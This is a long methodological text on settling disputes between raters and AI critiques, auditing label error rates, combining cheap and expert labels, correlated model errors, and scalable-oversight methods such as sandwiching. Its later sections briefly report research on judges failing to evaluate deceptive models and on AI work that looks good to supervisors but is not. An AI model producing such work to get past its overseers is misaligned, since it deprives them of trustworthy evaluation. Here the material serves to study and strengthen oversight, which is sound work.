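The first step is to choose an adjudicator. The original rater is the cheapest option and already knows the item, but may defend the first verdict or give in to a confidently worded critique. A different person helps only if they have more skill, time or tools. In one of OpenAI's experiments, contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a hard programming problem, without running the code. Showing them critiques made no significant difference to their accuracy. An adjudicator under the same limits would probably struggle too, but one who could run the programs might settle the question in minutes.

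An AI assistant should not vote on a dispute between its own critique and a rater. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a vote on disputes over their own labels while correcting a benchmark. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for unsupported statements in news summaries, and two of the researchers re-judged summaries on which the models and the benchmark's original label did not all agree. If the two researchers still disagreed after discussion, the majority of five labels decided: theirs, the two models' and the original. The researchers' votes canceled out, so whenever the models agreed with each other, their label became the final one.

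Hiding where each view came from prevents adjudicators from favoring people or machines on principle. In Peerify, the adjudicator saw the claim, the source material and both proposed labels in random order, without the models' names. Adjudicators could reject both labels, and did so in 8% of disputes in one part of the benchmark and 10% in another. A form that offered only "the rater is right" and "the critique is right" would have forced a wrong answer in those cases. When a person disagrees with an AI, removing the names may not be enough, because the writing style can reveal the source. An operation could reduce both views to the same short format.

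That format should include evidence from both sides. Atasoy and colleagues showed their adjudicators the models' explanations and the words the models objected to, but only the label from the original annotators. When both models contradicted that label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases in one dataset and 55 of 63 in the other. The models may have been right that often, but the adjudicators never saw the annotators' reasons. A fairer procedure would require whoever reports a flaw to mark the passage and explain the problem, and whoever disagrees to explain why the passage is acceptable.

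Discussion between experts has been used more in medical imaging. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* tested panels of radiologists on chest X-rays. Discussion usually settled disagreements within two rounds and made separate panels agree more often on most, but not all, findings. Two panels that decided by majority vote still often disagreed on several major findings. An operation can run the same test by sending some disputes to two separate panels. If their rulings often differ, the outcome depends heavily on who is on the panel.

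Discussion works best after everyone has recorded an independent opinion. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, three retina specialists each labeled every photograph separately, without seeing the AI's output. They then reconsidered the cases they disagreed on, this time knowing each other's labels, and a senior ophthalmologist decided any cases that were still unresolved.

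Some disputes have no good resolution. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares an inexpensive AI judge, JEV, with OpenAI's GPT-6. A team member who saw neither the official labels nor the judges' verdicts could not decide 7 of the 29 ordinary preference pairs on which the two judges disagreed, or 11 of 69 harder ones. An operation should record such items as disputed instead of forcing a verdict, particularly when two adjudicators still disagree after discussion or the guidelines support both readings.

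Accuracy figures also need to account for labels that remain disputed. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns against discarding unclear test results and suggests calculating a test's performance twice, counting the unclear results first as positive and then as negative. Similarly, if 10 of 1,000 labels remain disputed and 940 of the others are right, an operation can report an accuracy between 94% and 95%, counting the disputed labels first as wrong and then as right.

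### Second looks at "flawless" answers

OpenAI tried a large-scale version of adjudication in its 2024 CriticGPT study. McAleese and colleagues took answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to programming, and had a version of CriticGPT critique each one. Whenever the critique reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, they indicated that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

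The researchers presented this as evidence that the critic could find errors outside programming, and it is good evidence that many "flawless" ratings were wrong. But the difference between 24% and 6% doesn't measure how much the critiques helped, for three reasons.

Part of the difference comes from critiques that pointed out real flaws reviewers would otherwise have missed. Another part comes from how the answers were selected. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. If the flagged answers were worse to begin with, reviewers would have marked more of them down even without a critique. The rest comes from critiques that persuaded reviewers to lower ratings because of invented or trivial flaws.

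A better experiment would have the critic examine a random set of "flawless" answers, then randomly assign the flagged ones to reviewers who see the critique or reviewers who don't. Reviewers without critiques would also rate a sample of the unflagged answers. Experts would check every lowered rating, first judging the answer on their own and then examining each alleged flaw without knowing who reported it.

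The table shows a possible outcome, using invented figures that match OpenAI's 24% and 6% if the critic flags one answer in five.

| Second review | Rating cut substantially | Experts support the cut | Experts reject the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged answer, no critique | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Flagged answer, no critique | 14% | 11% | 3% |
| Flagged answer, critique shown | 24% | 17% | 7% |

Without critiques, reviewers would cut 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 14% = 6% of all ratings. They cut 14% of the ratings on flagged answers even without a critique, so selection accounts for 8 of the 18 points between 6% and 24%. Showing the critique adds the other 10 points, of which 6 are justified cuts (detection) and 4 are unjustified (persuasion). With 500 flagged answers in each group, the margin of error for the 10-point effect would be about 5 points.

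Selecting which answers to review is useful, even though it inflates the apparent effect of the critiques. In this example, reviewing all 1,000 answers without critiques would lead to 38 justified cuts, while reviewing only the 200 flagged answers with critiques would lead to 34 with a fifth of the work. McAleese and colleagues also found that reviewers caught problems more often, and encountered fewer invented ones, when they started with the critiques that a reward model had scored highest.

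### Invented flaws and overruled warnings

Adjudicators can make two opposite mistakes when they assess a critique: they can accept an invented flaw or reject a real one.

Longer critiques are more likely to contain invented flaws. CriticGPT's critiques averaged four comments. If one comment in ten were invented, a critique of that length would contain at least one invented flaw about 34% of the time. McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. They built a search procedure that generates 28 candidate critiques and chooses among them with an adjustable preference for length, but they didn't know what balance between catching real bugs and avoiding invented ones would be best for raters. An operation that prefers long critiques will catch more flaws, but its adjudicators will have more false ones to dismiss.

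OpenAI's form for rating critiques asked contractors separate questions about whether a critique missed a severe problem, contained a trivial complaint or contained a fake one. The contractors didn't know where each critique came from, and they could say they were unsure. The same questions would suit an adjudication form, since a critique can identify one serious flaw and invent another. An adjudicator who has to accept or reject the whole critique would get one of them wrong.

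Breast screening provides the clearest evidence of experts rejecting correct warnings. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used the records of 50,000 women from two British screening centers. Normally, two people read each mammogram. The researchers replaced the second reader with an AI and had 22 readers settle the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. The readers overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled its warnings about some women who were diagnosed with cancer at or before their next screening. Overall, the arrangement was about as accurate as two human readers, within the study's 5% margin.

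In the arbitration records, those overruled warnings look like corrected AI mistakes. The researchers could count them only because they had years of follow-up. Labeling operations seldom learn the outcome, although a program may later fail a test or a new source may settle a factual claim. Operations can keep the assistant's rejected comments and check some of them when better evidence arrives.

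### Judging first at Duolingo

*WhoSaidIt*, which hid the model's labels until annotators had made a first judgment, combined several of these safeguards. For this project, the language-learning company Duolingo had one trained annotator per language relabel short sentences for attributes such as whether the speaker is an adult or a vegetarian. A senior expert then reviewed selected disagreements between annotator and model, and some randomly chosen items. If a case remained ambiguous, the annotator's label stood unless there was clear evidence against it.

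This default protects labels from a merely persuasive model, but it also preserves some of the annotator's mistakes. Because every item ended up with a yes or no for each attribute, users of the data can't tell which labels were borderline.

Letting raters judge first also exposes more of the assistant's mistakes. In the running example, raters who have seen the assistant's verdict overrule it on 75 of every 1,000 answers and accept 70 wrong verdicts. Perfect adjudication of the 75 disputes would still leave those 70 errors, for an accuracy of 93%. If the operation instead compares the assistant's verdicts with the raters' first answers, it finds 220 disputes and only 40 shared errors. Perfect adjudication would then raise accuracy to 96%, but adjudicators would have nearly three times as much work.

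Duolingo's relabeling suggests that the original annotators were usually right when they assigned a label but, for most labels, missed around half of the sentences where the label applied. This overstates the problem in the full collection, because the researchers deliberately chose about two sentences where the model and the original label disagreed for every one where they agreed. The guidelines had also changed between the two rounds of labeling.

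Some of the disputes were about those guidelines. In English and Chinese, the old and new labels for the speaker's gender agreed barely more than chance would predict. Much of the difficulty was in deciding whether to infer a speaker's gender from a mention of their partner, which the new guidelines prohibited. When a ruling changes a guideline like this, the operation also has to relabel undisputed items that followed the old rule, many of which the model and the annotator may have agreed on.

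### Errors that nobody disputes

Suppose a rater and a critique agree on 900 of 1,000 items but are both wrong on 54 of those 900, and adjudicators settle the other 100 correctly.

| | Items | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Errors still visible in the adjudication record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 900 | 846 | 54 | 0 |
| Disputed, then settled | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 946 | 54 | 0 |

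The labels are 94.6% accurate, but the remaining errors don't appear in the record. Better adjudicators can't raise accuracy, because the current ones already settle every dispute correctly. If they got 10 of the 100 disputes wrong, accuracy would drop by only one point, to 93.6%.

The same omission makes the rater look more accurate than they are. If the adjudicators sided with the rater in 60 of the 100 disputes, the rater would appear from the record to have been right on 960 items, or 96%. The true figure is 846 + 60 = 906, or 90.6%.

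In medical testing, this practice is called discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. Researchers compare a new test with an older, imperfect one, use a third test where the two disagree, and assume that the results are correct where they agree. In an example from the FDA's guidance, the tests agree on 211 of 220 patients, and a perfect third test settles the other nine. The new test then appears to detect 45 of 46 patients with the condition, or 98%. It actually detects 44 of 51, or 86%, because both tests missed the same six patients with the condition and wrongly flagged the same patient without it.

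Discrepant resolution can only increase the apparent agreement between the two tests, because it can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The FDA points out that even settling the disputes by coin flip would have this effect. In its guidance, the FDA calls the procedure "a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect reference. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against it.

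The practice persists in research on medical AI. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* used the agreed grade as the reference when the algorithm and the human grader agreed on an image that nobody had adjudicated. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found other eye studies in which a single person graded the images and researchers adjudicated only the cases where the AI disagreed.

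*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes 86 disagreements between a new test for respiratory infections and an established one. A third test supported the new one in 55 of them, but the researchers were careful not to change any results, because they had used the third test only on disputed samples.

Recent corrections of AI benchmarks have the same weakness. Gemini's measured accuracy rose from 87.7% to 96.2% after Atasoy and colleagues replaced disputed labels in a set of 235 summaries, but they assumed that the labels on the 194 undisputed summaries were right. If 5% of those labels were wrong, Gemini's real accuracy would be about 92%.

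*JEV-as-a-Judge* corrected benchmark labels using a blind adjudicator, which rules out persuasion by the models. On 240 factual answers, the correction raised GPT-6's accuracy from 86.7% to 98.3%. The evidence didn't support the official labels on 24 of the 26 answers where both AI judges had been marked wrong. But across the three benchmarks in the exercise, the adjudicator examined all 163 items where either judge had been marked wrong and only 20 of the other 827. Even if all 20 of those labels were right, up to 17% of the labels on the rest could be wrong.

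### Checking some of the agreed items

The remedy is to adjudicate a random sample of the agreed items as well. If the operation checks m of the A agreed items and finds w wrong labels, it can estimate the total number of wrong labels among them as

A × w / m.

In the example, a sample of 200 of the 900 agreed items would contain about 12 wrong labels, which gives an estimate of 900 × 12 / 200 = 54 wrong labels among all the agreed items. The 95% interval runs from roughly 30 to 90, so the accuracy of all 1,000 labels is between 91% and 97%. This is imprecise but far more informative than a record that shows no errors.

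Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, worked out the method and its margins of error for medical tests. In their invented example, a new test and an older one produce four combinations of results on 3,000 specimens. Checking 200 specimens from each combination with a perfect test shows that the new test detects 95.6% of true cases, rather than the 90% found by comparing it with the older test. This takes 800 checks. It would take about 1,450 to get an equally precise estimate from specimens chosen without regard to their earlier results.

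Labeling operations can divide the items on which the rater and the critique agree into those judged acceptable and those judged flawed. Flaws that both missed are all in the first group. If that group is large, even a low error rate there can account for most of the wrong labels.

The adjudicator shouldn't know at first which items are disputed, or they may look harder for flaws in those. One solution is to mix disputed and undisputed items and have the adjudicator judge each one before seeing any label or critique. For disputed items, the adjudicator then reads the competing views and gives a final ruling. Keeping both judgments shows how often the critique changed the adjudicator's mind, and a second expert can judge how often the change was right.

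Settling a dispute is more likely to fix a label than checking an agreed item. In the example, the rater was wrong on 40 of the 100 disputed items but only 6% of the agreed ones, so each dispute is almost seven times as likely to lead to a correction. An operation that wants to fix as many labels as possible with a limited budget should start with the disputes. But the few errors it finds among the agreed items can lead it to others. If 8 of the 12 wrong labels in the sample break the same rule, the operation can search the remaining 700 agreed items for cases that rule covers and have someone judge them again without the assistant.

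## Estimating the error rate of finished labels

Adjudication corrects disputed labels, and checking some of the agreed items shows how many errors it missed. A random audit extends this check to the whole finished batch. Experts relabel a random sample of items from scratch, and the share of labels they find wrong estimates the share wrong in the batch. Because the sample is random, it represents the actual work, unlike the items used for a gold score, which are chosen for their clear answers.

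### The random audit

The operation first defines the batch, for example every label delivered in March for one task with one version of the assistant. The batch excludes gold items and altered copies, and the estimated error rate applies only to that batch. The operation also decides what counts as an error. It might count a wrong verdict, for example, but not a clumsy comment.

Once the raters have finished, a program draws the sample, giving every label the same chance of selection. The auditor then judges each item without seeing the original label, the assistant's verdict or its critique, any of which could lead the auditor to repeat a mistake the audit is meant to find. Finally, the operation compares the two sets of labels and counts the mismatches.

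Suppose the auditor finds 20 errors in 400 items. The error rate e is 5%, and the usual formula for a 95% interval,

e ± 1.96 × √(e(1 − e) / n),

gives 2.9% to 7.1%. The formula is slightly off when errors are rare, and a better method (Wilson's) gives 3.3% to 7.6%, or about 3% to 8%. In a batch of 10,000 labels, that means somewhere between 330 and 760 wrong ones.

If the auditor finds no errors in 300 items, the formula gives an error rate of 0% with no margin of error, which wrongly implies certainty. The operation can instead calculate the highest error rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean sample. Solving (1 − e)^300 = 0.05 gives e ≈ 1%, and 3/n is a quick approximation for a sample of n items. A clean audit of 300 items is therefore compatible with 100 wrong labels in 10,000.

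The precision of the estimated error rate depends on the size of the sample and barely on the size of the batch, unless the audit covers a large part of the batch. An audit of 400 items is about as informative for a million labels as for 10,000. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many items. If a contract allows at most 5% errors, a measured rate of 5% doesn't show that the batch complies. With 400 items, the auditor would have to find 11 errors or fewer for the whole interval to lie below 5%. The operation should fix the sample size in advance, because auditing until the result looks good makes the error rate seem lower than it is.

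### Sampling more where errors are likely

The operation can get a more precise estimate from the same amount of expert time if it splits the batch into groups with different error rates and samples each separately. Its records already contain two useful criteria for the split, which are how confident the assistant was and whether the rater followed it. The table splits the 10,000 labels of the running example by both criteria. The split by confidence is invented.

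| Group | Labels | Audited | Errors found | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident assistant, rater followed | 8,000 | 200 | 8 (4%) | 320 |
| Unsure assistant, rater followed | 1,250 | 100 | 30 (30%) | 375 |
| Confident assistant, rater overruled | 350 | 50 | 40 (80%) | 280 |
| Unsure assistant, rater overruled | 400 | 50 | 21 (42%) | 168 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 99 | 1,143 |

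The auditor found errors in 99 of 400 items, or 25%, but that figure is too high because the audit deliberately took more items from the worst groups. The correct estimate weights each group's error rate by its share of the batch, W:

e = Σ W × e_group = 0.8 × 4% + 0.125 × 30% + 0.035 × 80% + 0.04 × 42% = 11.4%.

The true rate in the example is 11.5%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(Σ W² × e_group(1 − e_group) / n_group), or 2.5 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 600 items to be as precise. The ideal split samples each group in proportion to W × √(e_group(1 − e_group)), which here would mean drawing about 50 more of the sampled items from the first group.

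Every group needs some items, even the first, which contains more than a quarter of the wrong labels.

Real savings may be smaller. Based on figures from the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, splitting by confidence alone would narrow the margin of error in a 400-item audit of the AI's verdicts only from 3.2 points to 2.9. Splitting by confidence helps most when nearly all the errors are in the low-confidence group.

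### Correcting a statistic with a few expert labels

Companies often want a statistic from the labels, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are flawed. They may have thousands of cheap labels from an AI judge or assisted raters and only a few hundred from experts. The cheap labels give a precise answer that may be wrong, while the experts' labels give a sound but imprecise one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine them. Their estimate is

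θ = (1/N) Σ f(x̃) − (1/n) Σ [f(x) − y].

The first term is the average of the cheap labels f on N items that experts haven't seen. The second, which they call the rectifier, is the average difference between the cheap label and the expert label y on n items that have both. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(σ²_(f−y) / n + σ²_f / N),

where the two σ² terms are the variances of that difference and of the cheap labels.

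Suppose cheap labels mark 20% of 10,000 answers as flawed. Experts label another 400 answers that also have cheap labels. The experts find no flaw in 12 answers that the cheap labels marked as flawed, and they find a flaw in 28 that the cheap labels missed. The rectifier is (12 − 28) / 400 = −4%, and subtracting it from 20% gives a corrected share of 24%.

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
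| Cheap labels only | 20% | 0.8 points |
| 400 expert labels only | 24% | 4.2 points |
| Both combined | 24% | 3.2 points |

Without the cheap labels, experts would have to label about 700 answers to match the combined estimate's margin of error. The cheap labels alone give the smallest margin, but their estimate is wrong.

If the cheap labels are poor, the combined interval can be wider than the interval from the expert labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the cheap labels a weight λ, computed from the data. A weight of 0 removes them from the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. In the example, the best weight is 0.73 and the margin falls to 3.0 points.

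*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that cheap labels reduce the number of expert labels needed by about R² × 100%, where R is the correlation between cheap and expert labels. In the paper's example, R² is 0.51, so the cheap labels save about half the expert work. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses the same quantity to choose among automatic metrics for comparing two translation systems. A metric saves more labels the better it tracks the difference between the systems on the same text. Even a metric that ranks texts backwards can save labels, since the formula corrects for the direction.

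According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that when an AI judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of reference labels needed by more than half. Companies testing their newest models often lack a more capable judge.

The method works however accurate the cheap labels are, but it requires the expert-labeled items to come from the same mix as the rest, so an operation can't reuse a set of difficult cases it collected for training. The AI judge must not have learned from the items used to correct it. The intervals also rely on reasonably large samples, although Angelopoulos and colleagues provide versions for small ones. Most importantly, the formula treats the expert labels as correct. If an expert label contains the same mistake as the cheap label, the rectifier is zero for that item.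 The method also corrects only the total, not individual labels.

### Testing whether an AI judge can replace a rater

An operation might prefer to replace some of its raters with an AI judge. Accuracy against a majority vote is a poor guide to whether the AI can replace them, because individual people don't match the majority perfectly either. Two tests from 2025 compare the AI with people directly. The Alt-Test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the AI agrees with the remaining people about as well as that person did. The Statistical Turing Test checks whether a panel that includes the AI agrees as much as an all-human panel. Both tests need the same people to label every item, which is rare in large projects.

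The AltRA-Test, which Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, introduced in November 2026, removes this requirement. It needs at least three human labels per item, from anyone, and works as follows:

1. Draw items at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original set.
2. For each one, draw three of its human labels. Make a copy of this panel in which the AI's label replaces one of the three.
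3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human panels and for the mixed panels.
4. Allow the mixed panels a small loss, equal to 10% of the human disagreement. If the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and the allowance is 0.04, so the mixed alpha has to be above 0.56.
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The AI passes if the mixed panels meet the standard in at least 95% of the repetitions.

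About 100 items are often enough. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The AI passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed on one set of reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness. People agreed almost perfectly on the loneliness dataset (an alpha of 0.90), and adding the best AI reduced alpha to 0.61.

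One image dataset had known answers, so the researchers could compare the verdicts with actual accuracy. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Because the test measures agreement with people, it can't detect errors that the AI shares with them. If people hardly agree with one another, even an AI that answers at random can pass, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. An AI can also pass against the whole pool of people but fail within some groups. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed overall, but only one passed within all 13 demographic groups.

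Because assisted raters move toward the model's suggestions, an operation should run the test only on labels from people who worked without the assistant.

### When the auditor makes mistakes

So far, the auditor has been perfect. Suppose instead that the auditor misses 40% of the wrong labels and raises no false alarms. A true error rate of e shows up as 0.6 × e, so a measured 5% means

e = 5% / 0.6 = 8.3%.

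The clean audit of 300 items would likewise rule out only error rates above 1.7%.

Auditors also reject correct labels. If s is the share of wrong labels that the auditor catches and f the share of correct labels that the auditor wrongly rejects, the measured rate m is e × s + (1 − e) × f, and therefore

e = (m − f) / (s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Gao and colleagues mention it as an alternative to prediction-powered inference. With s = 60% and f = 2%, a measured error rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of 5.2%. The two rates are close because the auditor missed about as many wrong labels as there were correct labels rejected, even though about 40% of the rejected labels were correct.

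The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimate of s. An operation can estimate s by planting errors among the audited labels or by having a second auditor repeat part of the work. If auditors miss between 30% and 50% of errors, a measured error rate of 5% implies a true rate between 7.1% and 10%, before any allowance for sampling error.

A larger sample doesn't correct for errors the auditor misses. The table shows audits of a batch of a million labels with a true error rate of 8.3%, where the auditor misses 40% of the errors and each audit happens to measure exactly 5%.

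| Labels audited | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 400 | 3.3% to 7.6% |
| 4,000 | 4.4% to 5.7% |
| 40,000 | 4.8% to 5.2% |

None of the intervals contains the true rate, and the largest audit gives the most misleading impression of certainty.

The benefit of adding auditors depends on why the first one missed errors. If the first auditor catches 60% of errors and misses the rest through haste, a second with the same skill would catch 60% of the remainder, and together they would catch 84%. If both auditors misread the same guideline or believe the same false claim, the second would miss the same errors as the first.

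### Correlated mistakes among AI models

Leading models' mistakes overlap, which weakens an AI auditor just as it weakens a panel of AI judges, even when the auditor comes from a different company than the assistant. This limits how well an AI auditor could serve as a low-cost way to avoid the mistakes humans share.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same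 answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models. Each judge scored weaker models too high because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. It scored stronger models too low because it rejected correct answers to questions it would have gotten wrong.

Later studies found similar patterns in other kinds of work:

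- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of them.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.
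- In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if they erred independently. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right in almost every such case.

The last result needs some caution because the reference was the majority view of 100 people, and people disagree on many of the items. Several of the models in these studies are also old. But Hossain and colleagues compared GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, judges from three companies, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 on one set of answer pairs. Item difficulty doesn't seem to explain the correlations. When the researchers adjusted for difficulty, measured by how weaker models did, the correlations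 among leading models hardly changed on one dataset and fell only slightly on another.

Suppose an assistant and an AI auditor are each wrong on 8% of two-option items, with an error correlation of 0.56. Both are wrong on

0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 4.8%

of the items, so the auditor misses 60% of the assistant's mistakes. If they made mistakes independently, it would miss 8%. The auditor is also wrong on another 3.2% of the items, where the assistant is right. If raters copied the assistant, the audit would therefore measure an error rate of 6.4%. That is fairly close to the true 8%, but half of the labels it rejected would be correct and most of the wrong ones would have passed.

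An auditor who can run the program or read the original source is therefore more useful than a second model that reads the same text.

### When no expert can supply the answer

Some items have no reliable reference label because nobody available can judge them. A long mathematical argument or a diagnosis that spans several specialties may be beyond any single expert. The operation can still draw a random sample, but it has nothing to compare the labels with. Two recent methods use weaker evidence instead.

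One relies on experts who can only rule answers out. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), the researchers consider cases where, for example, a heart specialist can't name the right diagnosis but can say that it isn't a heart condition. In the simplest version, there are K options and the expert rules out one wrong option, picked at random. A correct AI answer never matches the excluded option, while a wrong one matches it with probability 1 / (K − 1). The AI's accuracy is therefore

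1 − (K − 1) × (share of answers that an expert ruled out).

With five options and 5% of answers ruled out, the estimated accuracy is 80%. With 400 items, the margin of error is 8.5 points, compared with 3.9 points if experts could label the items fully. The estimate is also wrong if specialists rarely get the chance to rule out the mistakes the AI tends to make.

The other method extends peer prediction from people to AI models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, had a small model guess what one larger model would answer, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The second model earns

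log P(answer | the other model's answer) − log P(answer).

If its answer raises the probability from 30% to 60%, it scores log 2, or 0.69. Evasive or invented answers should score low. In the experiments, a conventional AI judge did worse than guessing when it evaluated deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, whereas peer prediction still worked with size gaps of more than 100 times.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy when all the models start from the same expectations, or when the pool is large and varied enough. However, the scores rank answers without giving an error rate. The method also rewards mistakes that most of the pool shares, because they help to predict the other models' answers.

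### Sandwiching

A different approach is to test the labeling process on questions that experts can answer, and then use it on questions they can't. Ajeya Cotra proposed this in 2021 in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* and called it sandwiching, because the AI's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Non-experts, who know less than the AI, use it to reach answers they can justify. Experts, who know more than the AI, only grade the results and don't help the non-experts. The difference between assisted non-experts and experts shows how far the process falls short.

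Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first such experiment at Anthropic, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered either 100 specialized exam questions or 100 questions about stories of around 5,000 words, which they had five minutes to consult. They could ask a chatbot anything. The researchers used existing answer keys instead of live experts.

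| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57% | 49% |
| Chatbot alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| Participants with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |
| Weighted vote of four assisted participants | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

People assisted by the chatbot did better than unassisted people or the chatbot alone. They learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic, to ask for quotations they could check, and to restart the conversation and ask about each option separately. They also became overconfident. On the exam questions where their combined confidence reached the maximum of 99%, they were right 81% of the time.

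The experiment was small, with five participants per task, and in some ways generous. The researchers left out the best participant because that person outperformed the chatbot unaided. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a rater on a truly difficult task never would. A more careful follow-up, *Confirmation bias* (2025), gave people unrestricted web search and a more structured way of working with the AI. Its assistance methods gave no overall advantage, and the researchers concluded that it isn't easy to help people outperform a model that is already highly accurate.

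The method is still used. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts guide a model that writes software specifications, and an expert who took no part in the process evaluates the result.

An audit can use sandwiching to estimate the catch rate it needs. If assisted raters catch 70% of the errors on questions that experts can check, an operation might divide the number of errors they find on harder questions by 0.7 to estimate the total. This assumes that the rate is still 70% on the harder questions, which nobody can check. Cotra acknowledges that she is very unsure how to verify success beyond expert level. She starts by assuming that methods that worked in sandwiching "stand a good chance of just continuing to work", particularly if they had worked in several fields and for people of several skill levels.

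That is a reasonable bet for questions slightly beyond the experts, and such tests can show whether the catch rate is already falling as questions get harder. The bet is weaker for new kinds of errors. One commenter on Cotra's post expected AI systems to produce work that looks good to human supervisors but isn't, and pointed out that business owners have hired lawyers for centuries without a reliable way to get contracts as good as an owner with legal training would get. Cotra agreed that this is a major problem to watch for. Experts may also miss such errors in the sandwiching experiment itself, which would then count them as successes.

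### Equal error rates, different models

Even a perfect audit of the error rate doesn't show whether the errors follow a pattern, which matters for training. Suppose two teams each label 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers and get 10% wrong. In 1,000 of the pairs, the worse answer is confident but false and the better one is hesitant but true. Team A's errors are spread randomly across all 10,000 pairs, while team B chooses the confident falsehood all 1,000 times and makes no other mistakes.

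In team A's batch, the better answer wins about 90% of the comparisons for every kind of item. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it scores ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2 higher than the worse one. Random errors make that gap smaller than it should be, but the better answer still ranks higher. The errors are less likely to cancel out for rare kinds of item. If a kind has only three comparisons, there is a 2.8% chance that most of them are wrong.

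In its batch, team B always chose confident falsehoods over true but hesitant answers, so a reward model that can recognize such falsehoods learns to score them higher. Training then makes the chatbot produce more of them. If pairs of this kind grew from 10% to 40% of the next batch, team B's error rate would rise to 40%, while team A's would stay at 10%. The audit measured team B's error rate on the old mix of answers, and training on team B's labels changed that mix.

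*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a related argument about AI systems that do safety research. It argues that when training rewards human approval, the remaining mistakes are increasingly ones that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper offers reasoning and examples but doesn't compare models trained on batches with equal error rates.

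An auditor can look for patterns by sorting the errors by type of item. If ten types are equally common and errors are random, 20 errors should include about two on each. Eight or more on any one type would occur by chance in fewer than one audit in 200, so a cluster that large suggests a consistent mistake that retraining or a clearer guideline might fix.

This only works if the auditor can recognize the errors. An auditor who also prefers confident falsehoods would find no mistakes in team B's batch. In team A's, the same auditor would reject 900 labels that are wrong and another 900 that correctly favor the hesitant answer, for a measured error rate of 18%. Team B's batch would pass the audit even though it does more damage in training, while team A's might fail.
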